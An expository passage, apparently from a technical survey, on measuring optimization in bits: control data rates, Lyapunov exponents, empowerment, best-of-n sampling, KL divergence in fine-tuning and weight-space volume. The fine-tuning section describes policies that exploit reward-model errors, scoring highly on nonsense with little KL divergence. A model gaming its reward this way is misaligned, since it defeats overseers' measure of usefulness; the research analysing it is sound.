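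Finding L_blind requires knowing how each action affects each situation, but not how the agent works. The Dovetail proof includes a procedure for calculating it. The procedure starts with a blind policy that chooses every action equally often, calculates how much each action contributes to the desired outcomes, and raises or lowers that action's probability accordingly. Repeating this brings the loss as close to L_blind as one likes, provided that some action can produce each desired outcome in each situation. In the simplified repair example, one round is enough.

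### Knowing how the world works

When Wentworth discussed the password example, one commenter doubted that the world often behaves like a lock. Another pointed out that knowing which catalyst to use for making ammonia lets people make huge quantities of fertilizer and explosives. The first commenter replied that this is knowledge of the world's laws, not of its current state.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure knowledge of this type. Their environment has n states, and the agent can take m actions in each. An observer doesn't know where any action leads, and starts by treating every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. The observer then learns which policy earns the most reward. Harwood and colleagues prove that this provides exactly

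n log₂ m

bits of information about the environment. For ten states and four actions, that is 20 bits.

The proof counts the policies that assign one action to each state. There are mⁿ of them, or about a million in the example. Almost every environment has a single best policy, because the environments in which two policies earn exactly the same reward have zero volume.

Each policy is also best in an equal share of environments. Suppose policy 1 is best in some environment. If we swap the effects of policy 1's and policy 2's actions in the states where they differ, policy 2 now produces the results that policy 1 used to, so it is best in the altered environment. The swap doesn't change volumes, so the two policies are best in equal shares of environments. Learning the best policy therefore narrows the possible environments to a fraction 1/mⁿ, which is n log₂ m bits of information.

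This information differs from I(X;C) in the Touchette–Lloyd theorem. If an agent takes the same action in every state, its actions carry no information about the current state, so I(X;C) is zero. But someone who learns that this policy is the best one learns as much about the environment as they would from learning that any other policy is best.

The result holds for rewards added up over a limited time, averaged over unlimited time, or discounted so that later rewards count for less. If the agent takes only one step, every state must be a possible starting state, since otherwise some of its choices would never matter. The reward must differ between at least some states and depend only on the state, which excludes goals that penalize actions. The agent must see the full state, and its policy cannot use memory or randomness. Harwood and colleagues list partial observation, memory and randomness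 as future work, along with policies that are good but not optimal.

The most important condition for applying the formula is that the actions are interchangeable under the observer's initial beliefs, though those beliefs need not be uniform. People usually know more than that about real environments. They know that the brake slows a car down, so learning that a good driver brakes at a red light tells them little. When each environment has one best policy, the information equals the observer's uncertainty about which policy that is, which is at most n log₂ m.

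The formula is also the same for every reward it covers. An agent that only wants to reach one state carries as many bits as an agent with a detailed ranking of all states. The number of bits therefore measures how many choices an agent has to get right rather than how hard its goal is.

### What an agent's success implies

To use the bounds on I(X;C), an observer needs to know what the actions do and how well a blind policy could perform. For the repair agent, the observer might test each repair on each fault, then record how often the agent succeeds. If the agent does better than a blind policy could, the observer can conclude, without inspecting its code, that its actions depend on the fault. To use n log₂ m, the observer needs to know that the policy is optimal, but not what the actions do.

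We can't infer the form of an agent's knowledge from the number of bits. A thermostat contains no map of the room, but its switching shares information with the temperature because a strip of metal bends. An optimal policy may carry 20 bits about its environment because a designer or a training process tried many alternatives and kept the best. The agent might be a table of states and actions that can't predict anything.

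Success at many different goals supports a stronger conclusion, that the agent must contain enough information to reconstruct approximately how its environment works. Harwood and colleagues discuss earlier work by the Causal Incentives Working Group on agents that can pursue any of a wide range of goals on request. An experimenter can ask such an agent to choose between making a certain transition happen at least k times in a fixed number of attempts and making it happen fewer than k times. A competent agent chooses the more likely outcome. By varying k, the experimenter can estimate the transition's probability from the agent's choices alone, and can do the same for every other transition.

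Failure implies much less about what an agent knows than success does. In the guessing game, a player who sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each never matches the computer's string. This player removes no entropy and does worse than a blind player, even though the computer's string can be recovered exactly from each entry.

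## Where the two families measure the same quantity

The Touchette–Lloyd theorem concerns the entropy that an agent removes, and Lyapunov exponents measure how fast errors shrink or grow. For some systems these two quantities are equal. Four results connect the two families, but they hold under different conditions and do not all connect the same quantities.

### Entropy and the sum of the exponents

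Entropy as defined so far needs a list of separate states. For a continuous position with probability density f, the usual counterpart is differential entropy:

h(X) = −∫ f(x) log₂ f(x) dx

A position spread evenly over a width w has a differential entropy of log₂ w bits. The entropy can be negative, but differences in entropy still make sense, because halving the width always removes 1 bit.

Suppose a smooth, invertible rule moves every state to a new one. If the rule multiplies volumes near x by a factor J(x), it must divide the density there by J(x), so −log₂ of the density rises by log₂ J(x). Averaging over all states gives

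h(next X) = h(X) + average of log₂ J(X)

Mackey and Tyran-Kamińska prove this in *Temporal Behavior of the Conditional and Gibbs' Entropies* and apply it to a weight on a spring. Friction makes the entropy of the weight's position and velocity fall at a constant rate, equal to the friction coefficient divided by the mass. *Prediction Accuracy of Learning in Games* (2024) uses the same formula for algorithms that learn to play games.

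The long-run average of log₂ J along a trajectory is the sum of the system's Lyapunov exponents. Because the entropy changes at each step add up, this sum is also the long-run rate of entropy change if typical starting points share the same exponents.

This explains why controllers B and D each remove exactly 1 bit of entropy per step, although D steers toward the wrong place. Both have an exponent of −1 bit as long as the push limit doesn't matter, which is the case for B when the start is within 2/3 of zero and for D when it is between −1/2 and 5/6.

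If B instead starts evenly spread from −1 to 1, the push limit affects a third of the starts. Small gaps between those starts double in the first step, while small gaps between the rest halve. The average change in that step is −1/3 of a bit, although the long-run rate is still −1.

The formula fails if the rule merges states, as controller A does when it sends a whole range of positions to zero. The distribution then has no density, and its entropy is minus infinity. The formula also fails with noise. If random noise disturbs B at every step, the position's entropy eventually stops falling because the noise adds as much entropy as the controller removes, but the exponent is still −1.

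The rate at which KL divergence changes also depends on the reference distribution. B's KL divergence from a fixed uniform reference rises by 1 bit per step as B's entropy falls. But if the reference evolves under the same invertible rule as B, both densities change by the same factor and the divergence stays constant. Mackey and Tyran-Kamińska prove this for a reference that the rule leaves unchanged. So the exponents give the rate at which a KL-based measure changes only if the reference does not already include the controller's effect.

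This rate also appears in physics, with the opposite sign. *Entropy Production* defines a coarse-grained entropy for systems that a thermostat holds in a steady state, and finds that the rate at which this entropy is produced equals the rate at which volumes contract.

### The data-rate theorem

A controller that merely stops errors from growing also has to work against the system's own expansion. Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009), in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, describe the minimum information it needs. Suppose a sensor sends R bits per step to the controller of a linear system. The system's eigenvalues λᵢ are the factors by which errors grow or shrink in its separate directions. Stabilizing it requires

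R > Σ log₂ |λᵢ|, summed over eigenvalues larger than 1 in size

The right side is the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents of the system without feedback. For the doubling position, this sum is 1 bit, as before.

Kostina and colleagues give a short counting argument. Suppose the multiplier is a and the sensor sends one of M messages at each step. After n steps, there are at most Mⁿ sequences of messages, and so at most Mⁿ combined effects of the pushes. For each combined effect, the starting points that end within a given interval fill a width proportional to 1/aⁿ. The share of starting points that the controller can bring into the interval is therefore at most proportional to (M/a)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero if M is less than a.

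A controller with exactly 1 bit per step can just keep the doubling position in bounds. Suppose it learns only whether the position is left or right of zero, and pushes toward zero with full force:

next x = 2x − 1 if x is positive, and 2x + 1 if x is negative

Under this "sign controller", a position that starts between −1 and 1 stays in that range forever but never settles, and evenly spread starting positions remain so. The slightest outward disturbance at the edge lets the position escape.

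Kostina and colleagues prove that when there is noise at every step, a fixed set of messages must have at least ⌊a⌋ + 1 members, where ⌊a⌋ is the multiplier a rounded down. A multiplier of 2 therefore requires three messages, or 1.58 bits. Each message can then identify a third of the current range. Doubling expands that third to two thirds, which leaves room for some noise. If the number of messages can vary between steps, any average above 1 bit is enough.

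If the noise has no upper limit, a rare large disturbance will eventually move the position outside any fixed range. Kostina and colleagues' controller therefore occasionally uses a message to check whether the position is still in range. If it isn't, the controller stops pushing and searches ever larger ranges until it finds the position again.

A high average data rate can't always make up for lost messages. Minero and colleagues consider a link that drops messages at random, including the extreme case in which each delivered message gives the state exactly. If the position doubles at each step, each lost message quadruples the squared error, so the average squared error stays finite only if the link loses fewer than a quarter of its messages.

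The theorem also assumes that the starting positions have a probability density. In Kostina and colleagues' exception, the starting position lies in the Cantor set, which is what remains of an interval after repeatedly deleting the middle third of every piece. If there is also no noise, 1 bit per step can stabilize a system with a multiplier of 2.9, although log₂ 2.9 is 1.54. At each step, the controller needs to know only which of the two remaining thirds contains the position.

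These rates are the minimum for stability, and faster control requires higher rates. Doubling adds one bit of entropy at each step. B offsets that bit and removes one more, so by the Touchette–Lloyd theorem its pushes must carry at least 2 bits of information about the position per step.

Dubnov (2026), in *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction*, warns against confusing three rates: how much a message could carry, how much of it the controller uses, and how much the system requires. The second is hard to measure. Dubnov simulated a four-limbed walker whose limbs shared readings from their force sensors, and trained networks to predict each limb's action with and without those messages. After the walker lost a limb and its central steering signal, the messages improved the predictions by an average of 2.3 bits per action, with a standard deviation of 2.3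 bits across training runs. The walker followed its path more closely than one whose limbs used only their own sensors (an average error of 1.6 versus 2.4), but this doesn't show that it was near any minimum data rate.

### Nonlinear systems and invariance entropy

Nair, Evans and colleagues, in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, asked what the minimum rate would be for systems that are not linear. Fritz Colonius and Christoph Kawan later proposed invariance entropy, which counts how many fixed sequences of actions a controller needs in order to keep a system within a region Q. Kawan (2020), in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, gives the definition as

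h_inv(Q) = lim (t → ∞) (1/t) log₂ r(t, Q)

where r(t, Q) is the smallest number of action sequences such that, for every start in Q, at least one of them keeps the system in Q for t steps. A controller that has received n bits can choose among at most 2ⁿ sequences, so the logarithm gives the number of bits it needs.

Any one sequence of t pushes can keep the doubling position between −1 and 1 only for starting positions within an interval of width 2/2ᵗ. Covering the whole region therefore takes at least 2ᵗ sequences. The sign controller needs no more than that, so the invariance entropy is 1 bit per step.

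In more complicated systems, the required data rate need not equal the sum of the positive exponents. *Invariance Entropy of Hyperbolic Control Sets* (2014) gives upper bounds on the rate in terms of the exponents when the controller can steer from any state in the region to practically any other. It gives a similar lower bound if the system is also uniformly hyperbolic, meaning that every direction steadily expands or contracts. Without such conditions, the connection can fail. *Invariance Entropy in the Dust* (2026) constructs a system in which nothing expands but the controller still needs a positive data rate, because its actions have to match an exact pattern built into the target region.

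### Pesin's formula

Part of a system's instability may never carry it out of the region. To measure that part, divide the possible states into cells and write down which cell the system is in at each step. The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is the average number of new bits per step in this record, for the division into cells that makes the number largest. Pesin's formula is

Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy = sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents

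Under the sign controller, an observer who records only "left" or "right" gets a sequence like fair coin flips, with 1 new bit per step. The controller's exponent is also +1 bit, because it pushes two nearby positions on the same side of zero equally, so the gap between them doubles. Under B, the record soon stops changing, and the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is 0.

This entropy is different from the one in the first result. In the earlier dough example, with exponents of +1 and −2 bits, a cloud of specks loses 1 bit of differential entropy per step. But each step also reveals 1 new bit about a speck's starting position, because stretching makes finer details of that position visible. Negative exponents count toward the rate of change in differential entropy but not toward the rate at which new information is revealed.

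*Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production* (Shah and Tiomkin, 2026) lists the conditions for Pesin's formula. The rule must be smooth, have a smooth inverse, and act on a bounded space. The long-run distribution of states must also be spread smoothly along the expanding directions. The sign controller and the dough break the smoothness condition because each involves a jump or a cut, but direct calculation gives the same answer as the formula for both.

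The condition on the long-run distribution matters more for control. Suppose a position doubles at each step. If it starts at exactly zero and nothing pushes it, it stays there. Its Lyapunov exponent is +1 bit per step, but its Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is 0 because the recorded position never changes. In general, the entropy is at most the sum of the positive exponents.

Kawan shows that this gap is a lower bound on the data rate needed for control:

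h_inv(Q) ≥ smallest value of (sum of positive exponents − Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy)

where the smallest value is over all the long-run distributions that can occur inside Q. The first term is the total instability, and the second is the part that never leads out of Q. For the doubling position, only one start can stay between −1 and 1 forever under a fixed sequence of pushes, so the second term is 0 and the bound is 1 bit. If Q already contains a chaotic attractor that keeps the system inside, the two terms can cancel, and the controller needs no continuing flow of information.

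This bound is the closest connection between the data-rate theorem and Pesin's formula, but Kawan proves it only for uniformly hyperbolic sets and under a further continuity condition. He shows that the bound is exact in two extreme cases, when all of the instability leads out of the set and when none of it does.

### Empowerment as a generalized exponent

The results so far concern information that a system produces or a controller needs. Tiomkin and colleagues use their approximation for small pushes and noise to connect exponents to empowerment.

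1. Follow the trajectory that the system would take with no pushes and no noise.
2. At each step, calculate how a small change in the state changes the next state. Multiplying these effects together gives the change in a later state caused by a small push.
3. Collect these changes in a matrix, with one block for each pair of an action and a later state.
4. Treat the matrix as a noisy communication channel. Its capacity, with the agent's power divided among the directions as before, is the empowerment.

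Different blocks of the matrix give different measures. Ordinary empowerment uses a whole sequence of actions and the final state. Another version uses one action and the whole trajectory that follows. A third uses one action and one state far in the future. If S is the block that links these two, and t is the number of steps between them, then the "control Lyapunov exponents" are

lim (t → ∞) (1/2t) ln(eigenvalues of S Sᵀ)

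Tiomkin and colleagues' formula omits the factor of 1/2, so its exponents are all twice as large but in the same order. If the agent can push the state in every direction, the exponents are the ordinary ones. Otherwise, they cover only the directions its pushes can affect. For example, if two positions double independently and the agent can push only one, the other contributes nothing.

In the doubling-position example, the effect of one push doubles at each later step. If the only noise is in the final observation, each additional step eventually adds 1 bit to the information that the push conveys, and this rate equals the exponent. If equally strong noise also disturbs the position at every step, the system amplifies the noise along with the push, and the information falls from 0.5 bits after one step toward 0.4. So empowerment grows at the rate of the exponent only if the system doesn't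 amplify much noise.

In the pendulum experiment described earlier, the other two versions brought the pendulum upright after about 10 seconds, slightly sooner than ordinary empowerment. Maximizing empowerment also balanced a pole on a cart, and a double pendulum with a motor only at the joint between its two links.

All three versions looked only half a second ahead in the single-pendulum test, so the agent followed local rates of expansion rather than true long-run exponents. The agent also knew the equations of motion. Tiomkin and colleagues doubt that always taking the action with the highest immediate gain, as their agents did, would work for anything as complex as a humanoid robot.

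### Controllable information production

Shah and Tiomkin did get a simplified humanoid upright, using a different measure and a planner that looks further ahead. Their measure, controllable information production (CIP), is the sum of the positive open-loop exponents along the agent's trajectory. These exponents measure how fast two trajectories separate when the agent repeats the same sequence of actions from a slightly different starting state. Because the actions are fixed, the agent can't correct the error.

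CIP comes from the theory of optimal control. For each state, an optimal controller has an expected future cost, and the curvature of that cost shows how much a small error matters. Working backward from the end of the trajectory, Shah and Tiomkin calculate two versions of the curvature. One includes the controller's corrections and the other omits them:

closed loop: Xₜ = I + (F + GK)ᵀ Xₜ₊₁ (F + GK)

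open loop: Yₜ = I + Fᵀ Yₜ₊₁ F

F is the effect of a small change in the state on the next state, G is the effect of a small change in the action, K is how the policy's action changes with the state, and I is the identity matrix. F, G and K may change from step to step. As the number of steps T grows, (1/2T) ln det Y₀ approaches CIP, and (1/2T) ln det X₀ approaches the sum of the positive closed-loop exponents.

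The doubling position has F = 2, so Y roughly quadruples at each step back and CIP is 1 bit. B's corrections make F + GK equal to 1/2. X then never exceeds 4/3, so the closed-loop rate is 0. B's exponent is −1, but the rate includes only positive exponents.

Shah and Tiomkin prove that CIP is at least as large as the closed-loop rate if the feedback is optimal. They note that the bound can fail for other policies, including neural networks. For example, a controller that applies −5x overcorrects and multiplies small errors by −3. Its closed-loop rate is 1.58 bits, while CIP is still 1 bit.

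Y soon becomes too large for a computer to store, so the method keeps its inverse and the logarithm of its determinant instead. The tests used chaotic systems with no controller. On the Lorenz system, a standard example with three variables, the method approached the known value faster than the usual method. On a system with 100 variables it gave 25.70, compared with 25.69 for the usual method. These results are good evidence that the method adds up positive exponents correctly, but they are not evidence that the sum measures agency.

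To test CIP as a motivation, Shah and Tiomkin used it as the reward for a planner that samples many action sequences, takes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. The agents received no other reward, except for a penalty on effort in two of the four tasks. The table shows the average height over the last tenth of each run, where 0 is hanging down and 1 is fully upright.

| System | CIP | Empowerment | Best of the other methods |
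|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Double pendulum | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Triple pendulum | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Humanoid | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The humanoid moves in a vertical plane and starts out hanging by its feet from fixed points. Getting it upright without a task reward is impressive, but the comparison with empowerment is not quite even, because the empowerment agent took the best immediate action instead of using the planner, although it knew the same dynamics. One other method, which rewards visiting varied states, used the planner and reached only 0.24 on the humanoid, so the planner alone doesn't explain CIP's success. Empowerment failed on the double pendulum with a motor at the base, which doesn't contradict its earlier success with a motor at the middle joint.

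CIP has an advantage over empowerment because nobody has to select variables for a mutual information. Shah and Tiomkin present it as free of designers' choices for this reason, but their experiments still needed a planning horizon and an effort penalty, and both varied between tasks. The method also needs the derivatives of the dynamics, which many simulators don't provide.

Despite its name, CIP does not measure whether the agent can control the information it produces, because the open-loop formula omits G, the effect of actions. A position that doubles at each step has a CIP of 1 bit even at 100, where no allowed push can bring it back. In the experiments, controllability came from the planner, which had to find actions that kept the body in an unstable position. Control Lyapunov exponents at least leave out the directions that the agent can't affect.

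### What "more Lyapunov" could mean

The next table gives these measures for the doubling position, in bits per step. B and D start where the push limit doesn't matter, and the sign controller's starting position is spread evenly from −1 to 1. The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy given for the system without a push is for a position balanced at exactly zero.

| Controller | Closed-loop exponent | Change in differential entropy | Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy | CIP |
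|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sign controller | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No push | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that is good at holding a target should make errors shrink, so its closed-loop exponents should be negative. CIP is instead high when the agent is in a state where errors would grow if it stopped correcting them. A humanoid balancing on its feet can have both negative closed-loop exponents and high CIP. If it lies down, its exponents may stay negative, but its CIP falls because errors no longer grow without correction.

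CIP is the same in every row because it depends on the system's instability, which all the controllers share. It can help an agent choose among states of one system, as in the experiments, but it is a poor way to compare agents with different bodies. In Shah and Tiomkin's tests, each system's CIP varied by at most 3 nats per second between hanging and upright, while the humanoid's was far above the pendulums' in any position. Ranking those agents by CIP would mostly rank them by how unstable their bodies are.

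A score equal to the open-loop exponent minus the closed-loop exponent would give credit for the correction itself. B would score 2 bits per step, equal to the minimum information that the Touchette–Lloyd theorem implies. The sign controller would score 0, even though it keeps the position in bounds forever, and D would still score as much as B.

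## Measuring the training process as an optimizer

The measures so far mostly apply to finished agents, but they can also measure the procedure that selects an agent's outputs or weights. Demski described training as mostly selection, and a random draw from the candidates is a natural baseline for selection. But even in the simplest case, the number of bits depends on what one counts.

### Three counts for the best of 16

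Best-of-n sampling is a way to improve a language model's answers without changing its weights. It involves drawing n answers to the same prompt, scoring each with a reward model (a network trained to predict people's preferences), and keeping the highest-scoring one. With n = 16, three reasonable measures of the amount of optimization give 4, 4.88 and 2.65 bits.

The figure of 4 bits is relative to the 16 candidates. Only one of them, the winner itself, is at least as good as the winner, and −log₂(1/16) = 4.

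The count of 4.88 compares the winner with everything the original model might have written. Let p be the probability that a new answer from the original model would score at least as high. For a single random answer, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It follows that −ln p has the same distribution as the time until a radioactive atom decays, with an average of 1. The winner has the smallest p of the 16, so it corresponds to the last of 16 atoms to decay. The first decay takes 1/16 on average, the next takes a further 1/15, and so on, which gives

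1/16 + 1/15 + … + 1/2 + 1 = 3.38 nats = 4.88 bits

This sum is the 16th harmonic number. It equals the expected bits of optimization when the original model supplies the reference distribution.

The count of 2.65 is the KL divergence of the winning answers from the original model's answers. Let q = 1 − p be the share of the original model's answers that the winner beats. An answer wins only if the other 15 candidates all score lower, which has probability q¹⁵, and it could have been any of the 16 draws. Selection therefore makes it 16q¹⁵ times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, ln 16 + 15 × (average of ln q). The winner has the largest q, so its −ln q corresponds to the *first* atom to decay and averages 1/16. The result is

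ln 16 − 15/16 = 1.84 nats = 2.65 bits

or ln n − (n − 1)/n nats in general.

| n | log₂ n | Expected bits of optimization | KL divergence, bits | Chance of beating one new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.44 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 3.01 | 0.92 | 80% |
| 16 | 4 | 4.88 | 2.65 | 94% |
| 64 | 6 | 6.84 | 4.58 | 98% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 10.83 | 8.56 | 99.9% |

A single random answer already averages 1.44 bits, so choosing the best of 16 adds 3.43 bits. The KL divergence is below 4 bits because the best answer falls outside the original model's top sixteenth about 36% of the time. Drawing until an answer lands in the top sixteenth would also take 16 draws on average, and would give a KL divergence of exactly 4 bits. However, this method requires knowing in advance where the top sixteenth begins.

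Once n is large, each doubling of n adds about 1 bit to each of the three counts. The counts differ in size, but they rank values of n by selection strength in the same order.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound, because the same answer may turn up more than once. Suppose a model can answer only yes or no, with equal probability, and yes is better. Best-of-16 then almost always gives yes, and the true KL divergence is just under 1 bit. The divergence and the expected bits of optimization both approach 1 bit as n grows but never exceed it.

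The formula is accurate if n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. For best-of-16, every answer must have a probability far below 1 in 256, which is usually true for essays but not for one-word replies. When this condition fails, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that uses the original model's probability for the winning answer.

The order of the two distributions affects the result even more than these corrections do. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − ln n nats for the reverse divergence, from the original model to the winners. The bound is 17.6 bits for n = 16 and grows almost in proportion to n.

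### KL divergence as a yardstick for fine-tuning

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning changes a model's weights to make high-reward answers more likely. Counting how many of the original model's answers score as well as the fine-tuned model's is impractical for high scores, because the original model rarely reaches them. Experimenters can instead estimate the KL divergence between the two models, because language models assign a probability to each answer. They sample answers from the fine-tuned model, divide each answer's probability under that model by its probability under the original, and average the logarithms of these ratios.

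OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses this number to measure "how much optimization we have done". Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. On tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats, or 14 bits, before the true objective started to fall. Best-of-n sampling would need about 60,000 answers per prompt to reach 10 nats. But "not all nats are equal", according to the post, since best-of-n achieves more per nat than reinforcement learning when the total is small.

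*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied this decline systematically. A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment and labeled the data for training a proxy reward model. The researchers then optimized against the proxy and tracked the gold score. The gold score's curve had a different shape for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n, so amounts of optimization by the two methods are not directly comparable.

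Trainers have often subtracted a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the policy's KL divergence from the original policy. The ideal policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. No other policy gets the same average reward with a smaller KL divergence. But as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, several recent methods for large language models work without the penalty. Researchers using these methods don't set the divergence, but they can measure how much results from training.

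Recent work uses it mainly to predict side effects. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model to pick up a can. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old abilities, even without a KL penalty.

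The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned model, measured on the new task. (This is the reverse of the order used above.) A curve based on this divergence alone explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image task and 71% in the language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship across its models and datasets, with a correlation of 0.52, and more divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

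The small image task also illustrates what is wrong with KL divergence as a measure of optimization. A network sees a handwritten digit and has to give any label of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. Suppose the original network gives all ten labels equal probability. If training makes it spread its answers evenly over the five even labels, its divergence from the original is 1 bit, in the order used for best-of-n. If training makes it always answer 4, the divergence is 3.32 bits. Both networks are always right about this picture, so the second one's additional 2.32 bits did nothing for the goal. (Garrabrant's measure, with the distributions in this order, would give both 1 bit, because it counts only the smallest change that would do as well.)

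In the experiment, supervised fine-tuning on arbitrary correct labels moved the network much further than reinforcement learning did. Ranking the two by KL divergence would therefore make supervised fine-tuning the stronger optimizer, even though both reached the same accuracy. The difference came from the choice of labels. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the correct labeling closest to the original network, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

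A small divergence can also accompany a large failure. Suppose a model writes one kind of nonsense once in a million answers, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 10,000 points. Raising its frequency to 1% adds about 100 points to the average reward, but the KL divergence from the original model is only 0.12 bits. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* shows that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size, some policies get arbitrarily high rewards under a KL penalty while being almost no more useful than the original. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, the best policy under the penalty is more useful than the original.

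### How small a target the weights hit

Pretraining starts from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from a capable model, so one possible reference distribution for pretraining is the distribution from which the initial weights are drawn.

The rule u = −kx from the four-controller example has a single weight, k. Suppose k starts uniformly at random between 0 and 4, and the loss is (k − 2)², the square of the factor by which one step multiplies a small error. Controller B has k = 1.5. The values of k that do at least as well run from 1.5 to 2.5, a quarter of the range, so a training process that stops at B scores 2 bits. A process that stops 1/16 away from the ideal value of 2 scores 5 bits.

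For a real network, the target is far smaller. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates this for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. The chance that randomly drawn initial weights would behave like the trained model is estimated at 1 in 10 to the power 360 million, or about 1.2 billion bits. "Behave like" means that the KL divergence between the two networks' predictions averages less than 0.01 nats.

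Their estimator measures the region of similar networks around the trained one.

1. Choose a random direction in weight space, starting from the trained weights.
2. Move in that direction until the predictions on a sample of text differ from the trained network's by 0.01 nats, and record the distance r.
3. Repeat for many directions.
4. Average rᴺ, where N is the number of weights, and multiply by a known constant to get the volume.

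Some directions never affect the output, which would make the volume infinite. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each part of the region by its probability under the initial distribution.

The exponent N makes the estimate unreliable. With 31 million weights, a direction in which the region extends 1% farther counts about 10^134,000 times as much. Nearly all the volume lies along a few very long directions that random sampling almost never finds. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid with half its semi-axes of length 1 and the other half of length 100. Its true volume is that of a ball of radius 10, but almost every random direction gives a distance of about 1.4. The estimate in bits is then too high by 2.8 per weight.

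To reduce this error, Scherlis and Belrose sample flat directions more often and correct for the oversampling. They find these directions using the gradient sizes that Adam, a common training algorithm, already records for each weight. The correction made the estimated volume much larger, but nobody knows how close it is to the true volume. They can prove that the method is extremely unlikely to overestimate a volume by much, so 1.2 billion bits is best read as an upper limit.

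The bound is probably loose, because it comes to about 39 bits per weight, while storing a weight at ordinary precision takes only 32. Either the method still misses a lot of volume, or the initial distribution poorly predicts where trained weights end up.

The target is also narrower than the one in Yudkowsky's measure, which would count every network at least as good as Pythia 31M, not only those that make nearly the same predictions. Reordering 1,000 neurons within a layer changes no predictions, and adding all the possible orders to the target would remove only about 8,500 bits. Adding networks that predict equally well in different ways could remove many more.

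### The local learning coefficient

A related measure, the local learning coefficient λ, describes how quickly the region shrinks as the standard gets stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the trained network's. For small ε,

V(ε) is roughly proportional to ε^λ

so each halving of ε adds about λ bits. In the one-weight example, the width of the region is proportional to √ε. This makes λ equal to 1/2, and halving the allowed loss adds half a bit.

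*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes λ as the effective number of directions in weight space that the data constrain. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, λ is half the number of these directions. Directions that don't affect the loss contribute nothing, so λ can be far below half the number of weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), λ can also distinguish networks with similar training losses, and a larger λ indicates a more complex solution.

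To estimate λ, the experimenter starts at the trained weights and lets them wander. Random noise pushes the weights around, while gradient descent and an additional pull toward the starting point keep them nearby. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the estimate as

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at the trained weights)

where n is the number of data samples and β sets how strongly the loss constrains the noise. If the surroundings are steep in many directions, the loss rises more and λ is larger. Researchers have applied the method to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* notes that this earlier work had no independently identified mechanism to check the results against, and no standard for how far the weights may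 wander.

Scherlis and Belrose measured the total number of bits, but they also varied their cutoff, which shows how fast the total grows. For Pythia 31M, each halving of the cutoff added about N/2 bits, as if the data constrained every direction. At this rate, a cutoff ten times stricter would add about 50 million bits to the 1.2 billion, so the choice of 0.01 nats has little effect on the total. Estimates of λ from training loss are lower than N/2. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the difference comes from using KL divergence in place of the loss, or from weighting by the initial distribution.

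### More bits, but not better generalization

As Pythia 31M trained, the region of similar networks shrank, quickly at first and then smoothly, so the number of bits rose as the model improved. Someone might conclude from this that more bits mean better training.

Another experiment contradicts this. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier normally, along with "poisoned" versions whose loss had an extra term that encouraged mistakes on a separate set of images. Both fit the training images well, but the poisoned networks did worse on new images and ended up in a smaller region. The extra term held back their learning, so they had the larger region for much of training. This reversed at around step 30,000, as they began to overfit.

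Bernstein and Yue (2021), in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*, explain why fewer bits are reassuring. Let I be minus the natural logarithm of the probability that random weights fit all m training examples without a mistake. Let "error" be the average error rate on new examples, over all the weight settings that fit. For yes-or-no labels, a theorem guarantees that

−ln(1 − error) ≤ (I + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

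for all but a fraction δ of possible training sets. With 10,000 examples and δ = 1%, an I of 500 nats guarantees an average error of at most 5%. At 7,000 nats the guarantee is about 50%, no better than guessing. That is roughly 1 bit per label, which is also how much information it takes to memorize the labels.

The theorem shows that if many random networks would fit the data, then most networks that fit it also capture a real pattern. It doesn't show that a network with more bits must generalize badly. Fewer random networks would fit noise, so a training process that memorizes noise gets a higher score for a worse result.

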